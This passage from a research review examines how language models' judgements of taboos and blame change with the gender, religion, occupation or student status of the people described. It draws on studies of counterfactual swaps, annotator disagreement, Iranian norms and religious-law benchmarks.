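|---|---|---|
| **Taboo for a woman** | 10 | 18 |
| **Not taboo for a woman** | 6 | 166 |

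The false-alarm rate is 14% for women and 8% for men. The 24 changed answers split 18 to 6. If gender made no difference, each answer would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

The number of changed answers would be much weaker evidence than their direction, because models also change their answers at random. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models the same personal dilemmas repeatedly and found that their answers changed in 4% to 13% of cases. At that rate, 200 pairs would produce 8 to 26 changes even if the attribute had no effect. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, which is why McNemar's test measures the imbalance between the two directions.

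Changing a trivial detail, such as the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts in the same study, hardly more than repeating the test unchanged did. Telling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. A gender swap should therefore change as few words as possible, and a trivial swap in the same sentence would make a useful comparison. Both versions need the same prompt, since two structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

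A swap can also change more than the researcher intends. If a woman introduces her boyfriend to her grandmother, changing "woman" to "man" makes the couple same-sex, which may be taboo for a different reason. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) handled this in two ways in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*. They wrote four versions of each of 11,270 conflicts from Reddit, one for each combination of the two people's genders, and repeated the analysis on the 6,855 that were clearly not romantic.

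GPT-4o rewrote the posts, and in a sample of 50, the narrator had the intended gender in 92%. Failed rewrites usually make a real effect look smaller, because some of the "women" being compared with men are still men.

### When the answer should change

A model that changes its answer when a demographic attribute is swapped isn't necessarily wrong. Saffari and colleagues report that in Iran, using a phone in class is expected of teachers but taboo for students, so a model that gave the same answer for both would be wrong about one of them. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Their example is that people use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight".

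Researchers therefore need a human label for each version.

| People's labels (man, woman) | Model's answers (man, woman) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, acceptable | Acceptable, acceptable | Unchanged and correct |
| Acceptable, acceptable | Acceptable, taboo | Changed, with a false alarm for the woman |
| Acceptable, taboo | Acceptable, taboo | Changed and correct |
| Acceptable, taboo | Acceptable, acceptable | Unchanged, with a miss for the woman |
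| Acceptable, taboo | Taboo, taboo | Unchanged, with a false alarm for the man |

Garg and colleagues avoided most asymmetric pairs by focusing on harmless comments, reasoning that changing the group seldom makes a harmless comment toxic. This approach doesn't work for taboos. In the bazaar example, changing only the dancer's gender makes acceptable behaviour taboo.

Without human labels for both versions, swapping the demographic attribute can suggest the wrong direction of error. Suppose people call 20% of a set of behaviours taboo for men and 35% taboo for women, while a model's figures are 20% and 30%. The swap shows that the model is stricter with women by 10 percentage points, which could suggest that it over-predicts taboos for them. But people are stricter with women by 15 points, so the model under-predicts those taboos.

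The Iranian dataset contains some material for such a test. Its annotators added entries when a behaviour needed different labels for different people, which helped increase the total from 1,500 to 1,699. A researcher could look for pairs among these entries and then write the missing versions of other entries. Ideally, different people would label the two versions, because someone who sees both may guess that the study is about gender and answer accordingly.

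### A regression for several attributes

When several attributes vary, a mixed-effects logistic regression can estimate their effects together. Sharma and colleagues used one with terms for the genders of the two people in a conflict, an interaction between them, and a separate baseline for each conflict. A version for taboos could use gender and religion instead, and add the human label:

log-odds of the model answering "taboo" = β₀ + β₁ Woman + β₂ Muslim + β₃ Woman × Muslim + β₄ Taboo + β₅ Woman × Taboo + *u*ᵢ

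"Woman" and "Muslim" are 1 if the person has that attribute and 0 otherwise. "Taboo" is 1 if people call that version of the behaviour taboo. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of answering "taboo".

- β₀ is the baseline, the log-odds of a false alarm about a non-Muslim man in a typical scenario.
- β₁ is the change in those log-odds when the person is a non-Muslim woman.
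- β₂ is the change when the person is a Muslim man.
- β₃ is the interaction. If it is positive, the model is more ready to flag Muslim women than the separate effects of gender and religion would predict.
- β₄ measures how much more readily the model answers "taboo" when the behaviour really is taboo.
- β₅ shows whether β₄ is different for women.
- *u*ᵢ is scenario *i*'s own tendency to make the model answer "taboo". All versions of the scenario share it, and the regression assumes that these values follow a normal distribution around zero.

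If β₁ is 0.69, being a woman doubles the odds of a false alarm. In a scenario where the rate for a non-Muslim man is 9.1%, the rate for a non-Muslim woman would be 16.7%.

Including the human label connects the regression to signal detection theory. If β₁ is positive and β₅ is zero, the model makes more false alarms about women but misses fewer of their taboos, as it would with a lower criterion for calling women's behaviour taboo. A negative β₅ means the model is worse at telling women's taboos from their acceptable behaviour. The effect of being a woman on the detection of real taboos is β₁ + β₅, so a positive β₁ and a negative β₅ can cancel, in which case the model makes more false alarms about women without missing fewer of their taboos.

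The regression separates the effects of gender and religion most clearly when every scenario appears in all four combinations of the two. Otherwise, it can separate them only if enough entries combine gender and religion in different ways. The Iranian dataset probably has too few such entries. Its eight published attribute counts add up to 618 across 522 entries, so at most 96 entries have more than one kind of attribute. The regression also can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded, such as women's entries describing less familiar customs.

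### Whose label counts as correct?

Even a perfect swap gives misleading error rates if the human labels are unreliable. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three native speakers of each dialect label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The annotators disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the labels were wrong on 30% to 45% of these comments, compared with 9% to 23% of those labeled unanimously.

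Disagreement among annotators can therefore produce a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose that a model is wrong on 35% of the behaviours annotators disagree about and 15% of those they agree on, regardless of the actor's gender. If annotators disagree about half of the behaviours by women and a fifth of those by men, the error rate will be 25% for women and 19% for men. The gap arises because the actor's gender affects how often annotators disagree, even though it doesn't affect the model.

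The choice of annotator can also change whether a model seems to over-predict or under-predict sexism. Of the three Moroccan annotators, two labelled just over half of the comments sexist and the third labelled about 35% sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of the first two 83% to 85% of the time, but matched the third's only 73% of the time. If the third annotator had been the only judge, the model would have looked much more prone to false alarms.

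A taboo depends on what the community thinks, and people often condemn conduct that those who engage in it find harmless. Having only women judge behaviour by women, or only students judge behaviour by students, can therefore miss taboos. Excluding the group being judged is also a problem. All three annotators in the Iranian study were Muslims, so no non-Muslim helped to decide what is taboo for non-Muslims in Iran.

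Research suggests that annotators' demographic attributes explain only a limited part of the variation in their labels. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, studied tweets that had each been labelled as sexist or not by six people. Their regression gave each tweet and each annotator a separate baseline, so that one unusually strict person would not be mistaken for an effect of gender or age. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together explained about 8% of the variation in the labels, and the content of the tweet mattered far more. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which such attributes explained only a limited part of the disagreement between annotators.

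These averages don't rule out larger differences on particular subjects. Saffari and colleagues report that agreement differed between their female and male annotators and suggest that gender may affect how people interpret norms about family roles and public behaviour. But only one of the three annotators was a woman, so it's impossible to separate the effect of her gender from that of her personal opinions.

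People aren't always consistent with themselves either. According to *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators were much more consistent, repeating their earlier label on 93.4% of 96 comments, perhaps because the researchers chose them after three pilot rounds and gave them detailed guidelines.

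The age of the judges may also affect how accurate a model appears. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models with 100 Americans who had estimated how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of conduct. Nine models came closest to the answers of people aged 18 to 29, and the other two came closest to the answers of people in their thirties. If this holds elsewhere, labels from young annotators, such as the students in the Iranian study, will make models look more accurate than labels from the whole community would. But the Americans agreed with one another no better than chance, so even the most common answer within an age group may not be very stable.

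Having several annotators judge each behaviour would be more useful than having one representative of each group, because researchers could then report what share of the community calls the behaviour taboo. They could also calculate the gap between women and men separately for contested and unanimous behaviours. A gap that appears only on contested behaviours may come from the choice of annotators, while a gap that remains after a swap on unanimous behaviours is much more likely to come from the model.

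## How does gender change a model's judgement?

In English-language tests that change only people's genders, models usually judge women slightly more leniently than men. They also judge conduct more harshly when it affects a woman, and this effect is much larger. Neither result obviously fits the Iranian study, where both the false alarms and the misses included cases involving women.

### Swapping both people in a conflict

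In the largest of these tests, Sharma and colleagues took conflicts from Reddit and varied the genders of both people in each one. The model decides only whether the narrator, who is the actor, is at fault. The researchers kept conflicts between two people of stated gender in which at least 70% of the forum's voters had agreed on the verdict.

Switching one person's gender changed between 5.2% and 19.1% of verdicts. The table gives the effect of putting a woman instead of a man in each role. "Odds" are the odds that the model blames the narrator, and "points" are the change in the percentage of narrators it blames.

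| Model | Verdicts changed | Woman as narrator: odds | Woman as narrator: points | Woman as second person: odds | Woman as second person: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-32B) | 6.3% | × 0.74 | −0.9 | × 3.5 | +2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | × 0.65 | −1.6 | × 9.2 | +8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.2% | × 0.48 | −1.0 | × 8.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | × 0.91 | −1.1 | × 2.7 | +9.4 |

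Some of the changed verdicts are random. When GPT-5 mini judged the same version five times, only 90% to 93% of its answers matched its most common verdict. But if all the changes were random, about half would favour women, whereas 64% to 73% did.

Odds ratios make the effects look bigger than they are in practice. GPT-5 mini blamed 14% of male narrators in conflicts with a man and 23% in conflicts with a woman. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.8, but the regression gives 9.2 because it estimates the change within a single conflict. Most of these conflicts are so one-sided that even a ninefold increase in tiny odds doesn't change the verdict. The difference in percentage points is a better guide to how many people a model would treat differently.

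When the second person was a woman, the models also rated her more sympathetic and reasonable, and less responsible for the conflict. The average shifts were at most about half a point on a ten-point scale. In most models, verdicts were more likely to turn against the narrator when sympathy for the woman rose more, though this doesn't prove sympathy caused the change.

### What the rewriting changed

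Human raters gave 100 of GPT-4o's rewritten posts average scores of 4.2 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.4 for coherence, and found about 3% internally inconsistent. In 8% of the audited sample, the rewrite got the narrator's gender wrong but the second person's gender right. Errors at that rate in both versions would shrink the effect of the narrator's gender by about 16%. This is far too little to explain why the second person's gender had an effect roughly three to nine times as large, in points.

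The rewriting rules sometimes changed more than gender. When a male narrator became a woman, his wife became a husband and any pregnancy became the narrator's. In one example from the instructions, a man's sister tells his pregnant wife to stop complaining. In the rewritten version, the narrator is pregnant and her brother tells her to stop, so the remark is now aimed at the narrator. Such cases must be rare, since babies were a theme in only 167 of the 11,270 posts.

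Romantic conflicts are a bigger concern, because swapping one person's gender can make the couple same-sex. In clearly non-romantic conflicts, a female second person still increased the odds of blame in all four models, but multiplied them by 2.1 to 4.2 instead of 2.7 to 9.2. The leniency towards female narrators remained statistically significant in three of the four models.

All the conflicts come from one English-language and largely Western forum, and its users voted only on the original posts. The study therefore shows that the models treat men and women differently, but not which verdict is wrong when the two differ. There is some evidence that leniency towards female actors differs from American opinion, since the American raters in the study by Rai and colleagues judged men's and women's norm violations alike.

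### When only the actor's gender changes

The result is similar when the narrator openly admits misconduct. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,298 such scenarios, each in a male and a female version. In the scenarios about couples, both genders were swapped, so a man who wronged his girlfriend became a woman who wronged her boyfriend. The models put the full blame on men 23 percentage points more often than on women. In public conflicts, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the other person had no stated gender and the gap was only 6 points.

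The smaller gap fits the finding that the affected person's gender matters more, although the two sets of scenarios also involved different kinds of misconduct. In the public conflicts, the answers treated the misconduct as about equally serious for men and women, with gaps of at most 0.17 on a five-point scale. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models, scored all the answers, including its own. In a sample checked by Si and colleagues, Gemini and human readers agreed 78% of the time on which answer in a pair placed more blame on the actor.

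Gender also affects whether a model labels somebody's claim to deserve something as fair. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo, 2026) started from 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", half of them fair claims and half unfair. The researchers made 27 versions of each sentence, varying the pronoun, the number of people and their gender, and asked nine models from six families to label every version "fair" or "unfair".

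All nine models called claims by women fair more often than claims by men. The gap ranged from 2.4 percentage points for the smallest DeepSeek model to 14.0 for Gemma 2 27B. It was about 5 points for GPT-4o mini, the model most closely related to the one whose errors the Iranian study analysed.

Most of the models favoured non-binary people even more. The largest reported gap between non-binary people and men is 29.5 points. The paper reports this gap for both Grok 4 and Llama 8B, and the two models also have the same gap between non-binary people and women, so one model's pair of figures is probably a copying error.

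Grok 4, the most accurate model, was 9.3 points more likely to label women's claims "fair" than men's, but its accuracy was nearly the same for both (77% and 75%). Gender seems to have changed how readily the model called a claim fair (its criterion, in signal detection terms) more than its ability to tell fair claims from unfair ones.

Part of the gap may come from the wording. Fernandes and colleagues marked gender in the first and second person by inserting phrases such as "as a man". If someone says that he, as a man, deserves a raise, it can sound as if being a man is the reason. The pronoun alone also had a large effect. Llama 3B called sentences about a third person fair 36 points more often than sentences addressed to "you", so a test of gender has to keep the grammatical person the same.

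### When only the victim's gender changes

The effect of a victim's gender is clearest in extreme dilemmas. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six decision models, which are language models that give a probability for each of a fixed set of options so that software can act on the most likely one. The models rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it is to insult, harass, abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The test used ten wordings, ran the scale in both directions, and covered four other threats, including a pandemic and a bomb.

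The average rating was higher for a male victim in all 120 combinations of model, act and threat. The smallest gap was 0.03 points. Perplexity's model had a gap of 2.76 points for harassment under the nuclear threat.

Without a threat, the gender gaps for harassment, abuse and torture nearly disappeared (−0.02 to +0.22). The models may have rated these acts near the bottom of the scale whoever the victim was, leaving little room for a difference. Four models still rated insulting a woman as worse than insulting a man, by 0.39 to 0.75 points. Si and colleagues also found that gender gaps tended to shrink as misconduct became more severe. This suggests looking for gender effects in judgements of taboos among borderline behaviours first.

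Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, put the nuclear dilemma to ten chat models, asking about each act 50 times. The models rated whether the act was acceptable from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
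| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

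Seven of the ten models accepted violence against men more readily than violence against women for at least one of the two acts. The other three gave the same answer every time, so this question could not reveal a gender gap in them. Gemini and Claude Fable 5 together refused to answer 24 times, always when the victim was a woman.

The models differ so much that a gap in one is little evidence of a gap in another. Each act also had only one wording, so the 50 repetitions don't show how much a result as strange as Claude Sonnet 4.6's depends on that wording.

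People were also more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman in experiments cited by Bolzoni and Capraro. Another study they cite found no difference when the decision-maker's gender changed. The models' protectiveness towards female victims may therefore exaggerate a human tendency. These studies offer less evidence that people share the models' leniency towards female actors.

### Gender in Persian politeness

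The closest evidence from Iranian culture comes from TaarofBench, a benchmark introduced in *We Politely Insist*. It has 450 scenarios in which the model and the user each play a character. For example, the user offers to pay for dinner, and an Iranian in the model's role would be expected to insist on paying instead. To test the effect of gender, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the user was a man or a woman. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the Iranian expectation, and it agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50.

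All five models gave more correct replies when the user was a woman. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o (43.6% against 30.9%) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4% against 32.7%), or about 14 or 15 more correct replies out of 110.

Better scores with women don't necessarily mean that a model knows better how to treat them. All 110 pairs called for *taarof*, so a model that refuses and insists more often with women would score higher. The same habit could cause more mistakes with women where *taarof* is out of place, but the gender test included no such situations. Part of the difference may also be realistic, because some research on Persian suggests that Iranians use more *taarof* with women.

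GPT-4o sometimes cited gender to explain its replies. It insisted on paying because "it's customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal", although nobody had told it that its character was a man. In another scenario, it declined a female co-worker's offer to share her lunch, saying that sharing food would be inappropriate "especially given our genders". An Iranian might well decline the first offer out of politeness, so the reply can pass the test. But GPT-4o treated an ordinary, friendly offer as improper because a woman made it, which is similar to a false alarm.

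The participants from outside Iran made similar mistakes, such as explaining that men should carry the heavier bags. A model could have learned these assumptions from text written almost anywhere.

TaarofBench measures how a model behaves towards women, not whether it calls women's own conduct taboo, so it can't directly confirm the Iranian study's lists.

### Why are women on both Iranian lists?

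A model that judges women's actions leniently should miss more of the taboos that apply to women and raise fewer false alarms about them. So only the false alarms in the Iranian study seem to conflict with the English-language results, and that conflict may not be real.

Based on GPT-5 mini's results on the Reddit conflicts, a researcher would need about 2,900 swapped pairs for an 80% chance of detecting its leniency towards female narrators, but only about 140 for the effect of the second person's gender. The Iranian dataset has only 161 entries that mention gender, and they are not swapped pairs. If all of them concerned a woman, a leniency of 1.6 points would change two or three answers, so the error lists are too coarse to confirm or contradict such an effect.

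Blame also differs from taboo. Judging blame involves weighing one person's conduct against another's interests, and the models' strongest gender effect came from the gender of the person affected by the conduct. Many taboo acts, such as a woman going out without a hijab, wrong nobody in particular, so this stronger effect cannot arise.

A model's responses can also be sympathetic to women and still restrict them. In one TaarofBench scenario, a woman offers to stay behind with the camping gear, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's response includes the objection that it isn't safe for a woman to be alone. The same protective attitude might lead a model to favour a woman in a quarrel but predict a taboo that doesn't exist when she wants to camp alone. Sharma and colleagues make a related point about benevolent sexism, which idealises women while treating them as dependent. No study has yet tested whether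 this protective attitude causes models to over-predict taboos.

A simpler explanation for the misses is that Iranian norms differ by gender. A model that ignores gender treats people fairly in most Reddit conflicts but will be wrong about Iran wherever a rule binds only women. In an example from Saffari and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled travelling abroad without a spouse's permission "Expected", though the prompt named Iran, where this is taboo for women. Its answer to a user who asked in Farsi was that she could introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother. GPT-4o would have been more accurate in both cases if it had given gender more weight, so special leniency towards women isn't needed to explain either miss.

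The same model can easily miss a real restriction on women in one setting and predict a nonexistent one in another, as GPT-4o did with the shared lunch. Women would then appear on both lists even if the model were no stricter or more lenient with them overall.

Asking the models to answer as Iranians is only a limited test of how they apply Iranian gender norms. Sharma and colleagues told the models to respond to 766 of the Reddit conflicts as a person, a man or a woman from each of 19 countries, including Iran. For the three models with enough changed verdicts to compare, making the second person female increased blame under every nationality, while the leniency towards female narrators was less consistent. The effect was no weaker for countries with greater gender equality. But the prompts changed only who was judging. The conflicts still came from a mostly Western forum and included few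 situations in which an Iranian would apply different rules to men and women.

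## How do religion, occupation and student status change a model's judgement?

Researchers have tested the effect of gender far more thoroughly than that of religion or occupation. The Iranian study also lists Muslims, non-Muslims, teachers and students among the groups involved in the errors it found. Many recent studies examine religion and AI, but they test knowledge of religious law, advice about faith or the wording of an email, not whether a model calls somebody's behaviour taboo.

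These studies still help with three questions: whether a model has learned a religion's rules, whether it applies them to people outside that religion, and whether it predicts that every believer will follow them. Suppose a model has to judge someone who eats lunch at home during Ramadan, the month in which Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. If it hasn't learned the rule, it will miss a taboo. It will raise false alarms if it hasn't learned the exceptions, such as illness and travel, if it applies the rule to a Christian, or if it assumes that all Muslims fast and that their communities all condemn those who don't.

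### Do models know the rules?

The best models do well on multiple-choice questions about Islam. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 Arabic questions about the Quran, the hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) and *fiqh* (Islamic law). Average scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, where guessing would get 25%. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, GPT-5 got 89.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86.2%.

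Only a third of that score depends on rules of conduct. The Quran questions cover facts such as how many verses a chapter has, and some of the hadith questions are about which collection a report comes from. A model could answer all of these correctly and still give the wrong answer on whether a sick person has to fast. The legal questions also come from one encyclopedia of the four main Sunni schools of law, so they are of little use for testing a model on Iran, where most Muslims are Shia.

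Models did much worse on a test that didn't offer them a choice of answers. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) has 718 tasks drawn from 38 legal texts belonging to four Sunni and three Shi'i schools. The best of nine models was correct 67.65% of the time and invented or misattributed material 21.25% of the time. Several models were correct less than 35% of the time. Worked examples in the prompt improved only two models by more than 1%.

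Six of the nine models also accepted false premises more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. This could cause either kind of taboo error. A user who asks how to atone for eating while ill in Ramadan may be assuming a prohibition that doesn't apply, and a model that accepts that assumption raises a false alarm. If the user wrongly assumes that something is allowed, a model that accepts the assumption produces a miss. Elmahjub and colleagues don't separate the two cases.

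Models also answer more accurately about some groups of Muslims than others. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) introduced FiqhQA, a set of questions about rulings, sorted by the four Sunni schools. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 46% correctly in English and 28% in Arabic, and did better on the Hanafi school (56%) than on the Maliki school (37%). Gemini got only 1% of the questions wrong, but it declined to answer 90% of them, so it would rarely help someone who wants to know the rule.

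A legal ruling differs from a taboo, though, because people may tolerate something that jurists forbid or feel ashamed of something that jurists allow. A model could therefore know Islamic law very well and still misjudge what Muslims in a particular town would think of a neighbour.

### Do models apply a religion's rules to other people?

In the most relevant experiment, Khan, Umer and colleagues (*When Personalization Becomes Bias*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to write a short email from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. For each purchase, the prompts differed only in the stated religions. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion, which makes 16 pairings. Three researchers each ran every prompt, producing 432 emails.

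When the prompt gave a religion for the adviser but none for the client, the emails drew on the adviser's religion in 21 of 27 combinations of religion, decision and chatbot. Khan and colleagues sometimes call these clients "non-religious", but the prompt described them only as "a financial client". The result therefore applies to clients whose religion is unknown, and chatbots might write differently to a client they knew to be an atheist.

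Only 13% to 18% of each chatbot's emails contained no religious language. That share includes the one pairing in 16 that mentioned no religion and always produced a neutral email. Without that pairing, the share falls to about 7% to 13%.

Khan and colleagues count all religious language as bias, including a reference to halal investments in an email to a Muslim. Many clients would welcome such a reference. Much of the result also has an innocent explanation, since someone who asks for an email from "a Muslim financial advisor" probably mentions the religion for a reason, and a human copywriter might well use it.

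These emails show how a model frames its advice rather than whether it predicts a taboo. Recommending a house as a blessing, for example, doesn't forbid anything. Telling a client of unknown religion to avoid interest would be closer to a false alarm, but the published categories group rules like this with scripture and good wishes.

Models rarely bring up religion when the question doesn't mention it. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 everyday ethical questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the answers and found a reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader in about 8% of them.

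Wingate and colleagues had 1,125 Americans rate whether they would expect answers to a pool of 343 questions to refer to religion. The average rating was about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which meant "maybe". The researchers then kept the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people and models, so the 8% understates how often models refer to religion in general. The participants also had in mind a conversation between two ordinary people, and they may expect something different from a chatbot.

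The scoring looks a little harsh too. Wingate and colleagues print one answer as an example of silence about religion, even though GPT-5.4 suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor" in it. They are also inconsistent about grief, saying in one place that models mention religion relatively often on that topic and in another that they rarely do. The low average is more reliable than any differences between topics.

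Together, the two studies suggest that a model may rely too heavily on a religion when the prompt names one, and that it falls back on secular advice when the prompt names none. For taboos, this would mean more false alarms when a scenario states somebody's religion and more misses when a devout user doesn't mention theirs. Neither study tested this, and they used different tasks, so it is only a guess.

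### Do models treat all believers alike?

Sunni schools of law disagree about some rules, and Abdelaal and colleagues used these disagreements to test which school a model follows by default. In 800 of their questions, each of the four options is correct according to a different school. They give the example of praying the five daily prayers in a group, which the Maliki school recommends, the Shafi'i school makes a duty of the community as a whole, and the Hanbali school makes a duty of the individual. A Muslim who stays at home to pray could therefore be at fault under the Hanbali school but not under the Maliki school.

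The models' preferences varied. Abdelaal and colleagues would call a model unbiased if it chose each school 25% of the time, but that is an odd standard for giving advice. If the four schools give four different rulings, such a model would give a Maliki user the Maliki answer only a quarter of the time. Asking which school the user follows would be more helpful, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow it.

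Models also guess people's religion from as little as a name. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of people and compared the results with American statistics. In one version, the prompt gave a name that hinted at gender or race. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 500 profiles for each gender. The American figures are calculated from the published effect sizes.

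| | Christian, model | Christian, US | No religion, model | No religion, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male names | 54% | 67% | 43% | 27% |
| Female names | 86% | 76% | 13% | 19% |

American women are about 9 percentage points more likely than men to be Christian, but in the model's profiles the gap was 33 points. GPT-4o-mini made 46% of people with typically Black names Muslim, compared with about 2% in the American figures, and 80% of people with typically white names Jewish, compared with about 3%. The 46% and 80% figures are each based on 50 profiles and may depend heavily on which names the researchers picked.

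This matters for taboos because most scenarios, including those in the Iranian dataset, don't state a religion. If a model implicitly assumes that a character is Muslim, it may judge the character by Muslim rules. Wang and colleagues measured only the assignment of a religion, not any judgement of conduct.

There is less evidence on whether models expect all members of a religion to be equally devout. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that simulated survey answers depended far more on group membership than real people's answers do, but its results concern groups such as political camps and countries. In *Divine LLaMAs* (2024), models attributed different emotions to people depending on their level of observance as well as their religion, but this doesn't show that the differences were accurate. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*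 (2025) compared real people in Bangladesh with model-generated characters defined by religion, gender or politics. Raters scored the real people's answers higher in every category, but the characters' lower scores don't necessarily mean that they were too devout.

### Advice about changing religion

Religious bias in language models used to be much cruder. OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its paper on GPT-3, that "terrorist" was among the 40 words most strongly associated with Islam in the model's output. A 2021 study found that 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. GPT-3 was continuing sentences rather than judging conduct, so these results are very weak evidence of how a 2026 model would label a behaviour.

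The figures from 2021 appear in a study of newer models by Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They posed as a user who has belonged to one religion for life and now feels drawn to another, and asked 20 models for their thoughts. The 14 religious groups, which included atheists and agnostics, gave 182 possible moves and 3,640 answers. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the move) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Its ratings agreed well with those of six human raters, though they were compared on only 28 answers.

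Every model treated at least some religions differently depending on whether the user was joining or leaving. On average, the models favoured Catholics, Bahá'ís and Sikhs, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheists and agnostics. The odds that a model would encourage joining the Jehovah's Witnesses were 67% lower than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage leaving were 58% higher.

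The models often disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. The religions involved explained about 30% of the variation in the ratings, the model about 15%, and the combination of model and religion about 21%. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that the differences come from the training that follows the initial training on raw text, since that text should be similar for all the models.

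Some of the answers generalise about a whole group. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user who was considering the Jehovah's Witnesses that the organisation has "high-control religious group characteristics". That may be a fair warning about the institution, but applying it to an individual Witness could lead a model to predict rules that the person's own congregation doesn't enforce.

Changing religion can be taboo, so this study is the most relevant of the religious ones. Israelsen and colleagues tested whether models treat joining and leaving a religion alike, and on average the models came close to doing so for both Sunni and Shia Islam. But if a community welcomes converts and treats leaving as forbidden, a model that responds equally warmly to both will miss the taboo. To detect this, the researchers would have to name a community and ask how its members would react, which their prompt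 didn't do.

### When a norm depends on a role

Roles raise a different problem because they often change the right answer. Ziems and colleagues designed NormBank around this dependence on roles. In one of their examples, spitting at a dentist's office is "unexpected" if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in. Presumably a patient in the chair may spit when told to, so knowing that somebody is a patient isn't enough to judge the behaviour.

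Roles and circumstances can also interact. A waiter may drink a soda, and people may generally drink soda while they work, but a waiter may not drink one while serving. A model that learned the first two rules separately and combined them would get the third wrong.

To build the collection, Ziems and colleagues had GPT-3 suggest 928 roles for 129 settings, such as a restaurant or a bus, along with things people might do there. Contributors then chose circumstances that would make each behaviour "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". The norms cover 70,215 situations and average 2.6 conditions each, most often facts about the person or their role.

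Three small models trained on these norms then predicted the labels for combinations of setting and behaviour they had not seen. The best, RoBERTa, was right 75.4% of the time, with an F1 of 72.1%. The result shows that models can learn these patterns, but all three predate the chatbot era, so it does not show how well current systems do.

Some of what the models learned may also be false. When Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check a sample of the human-written situations, a majority agreed with only 55% of the labels. RoBERTa may therefore have learned the contributors' habits as well as real norms. This is especially worrying for religion. About 24% of the norms mention an attribute such as religion, gender, age or country, and Americans wrote them all, whichever community they concern. Ziems and colleagues themselves generalize about Muslims when they write that people in "an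 Islamic cultural context" may not dance in public with the opposite sex.

GPT-3 sometimes attached a norm to the wrong feature of a situation. When prompted for a condition that would make drinking milk on an athletic field unexpected, it answered that the person is not the coach. A smaller model trained on NormBank gave a better answer, that the person is an athlete in the middle of a game. GPT-3's mistake would look like a bias about coaches in a list of errors by occupation, but it has more to do with poor modelling of milk and sport.

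Later studies of roles mostly address other questions. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024), a pilot study, tested whether three models could find breaches of ten norms in stories about a family. The prompt stated the norms, so the models only had to apply them. They were right about 85% of the time on norms tied to a role and less often on general ones. A norm that names a role may be easier to apply because it specifies whose behaviour to check.

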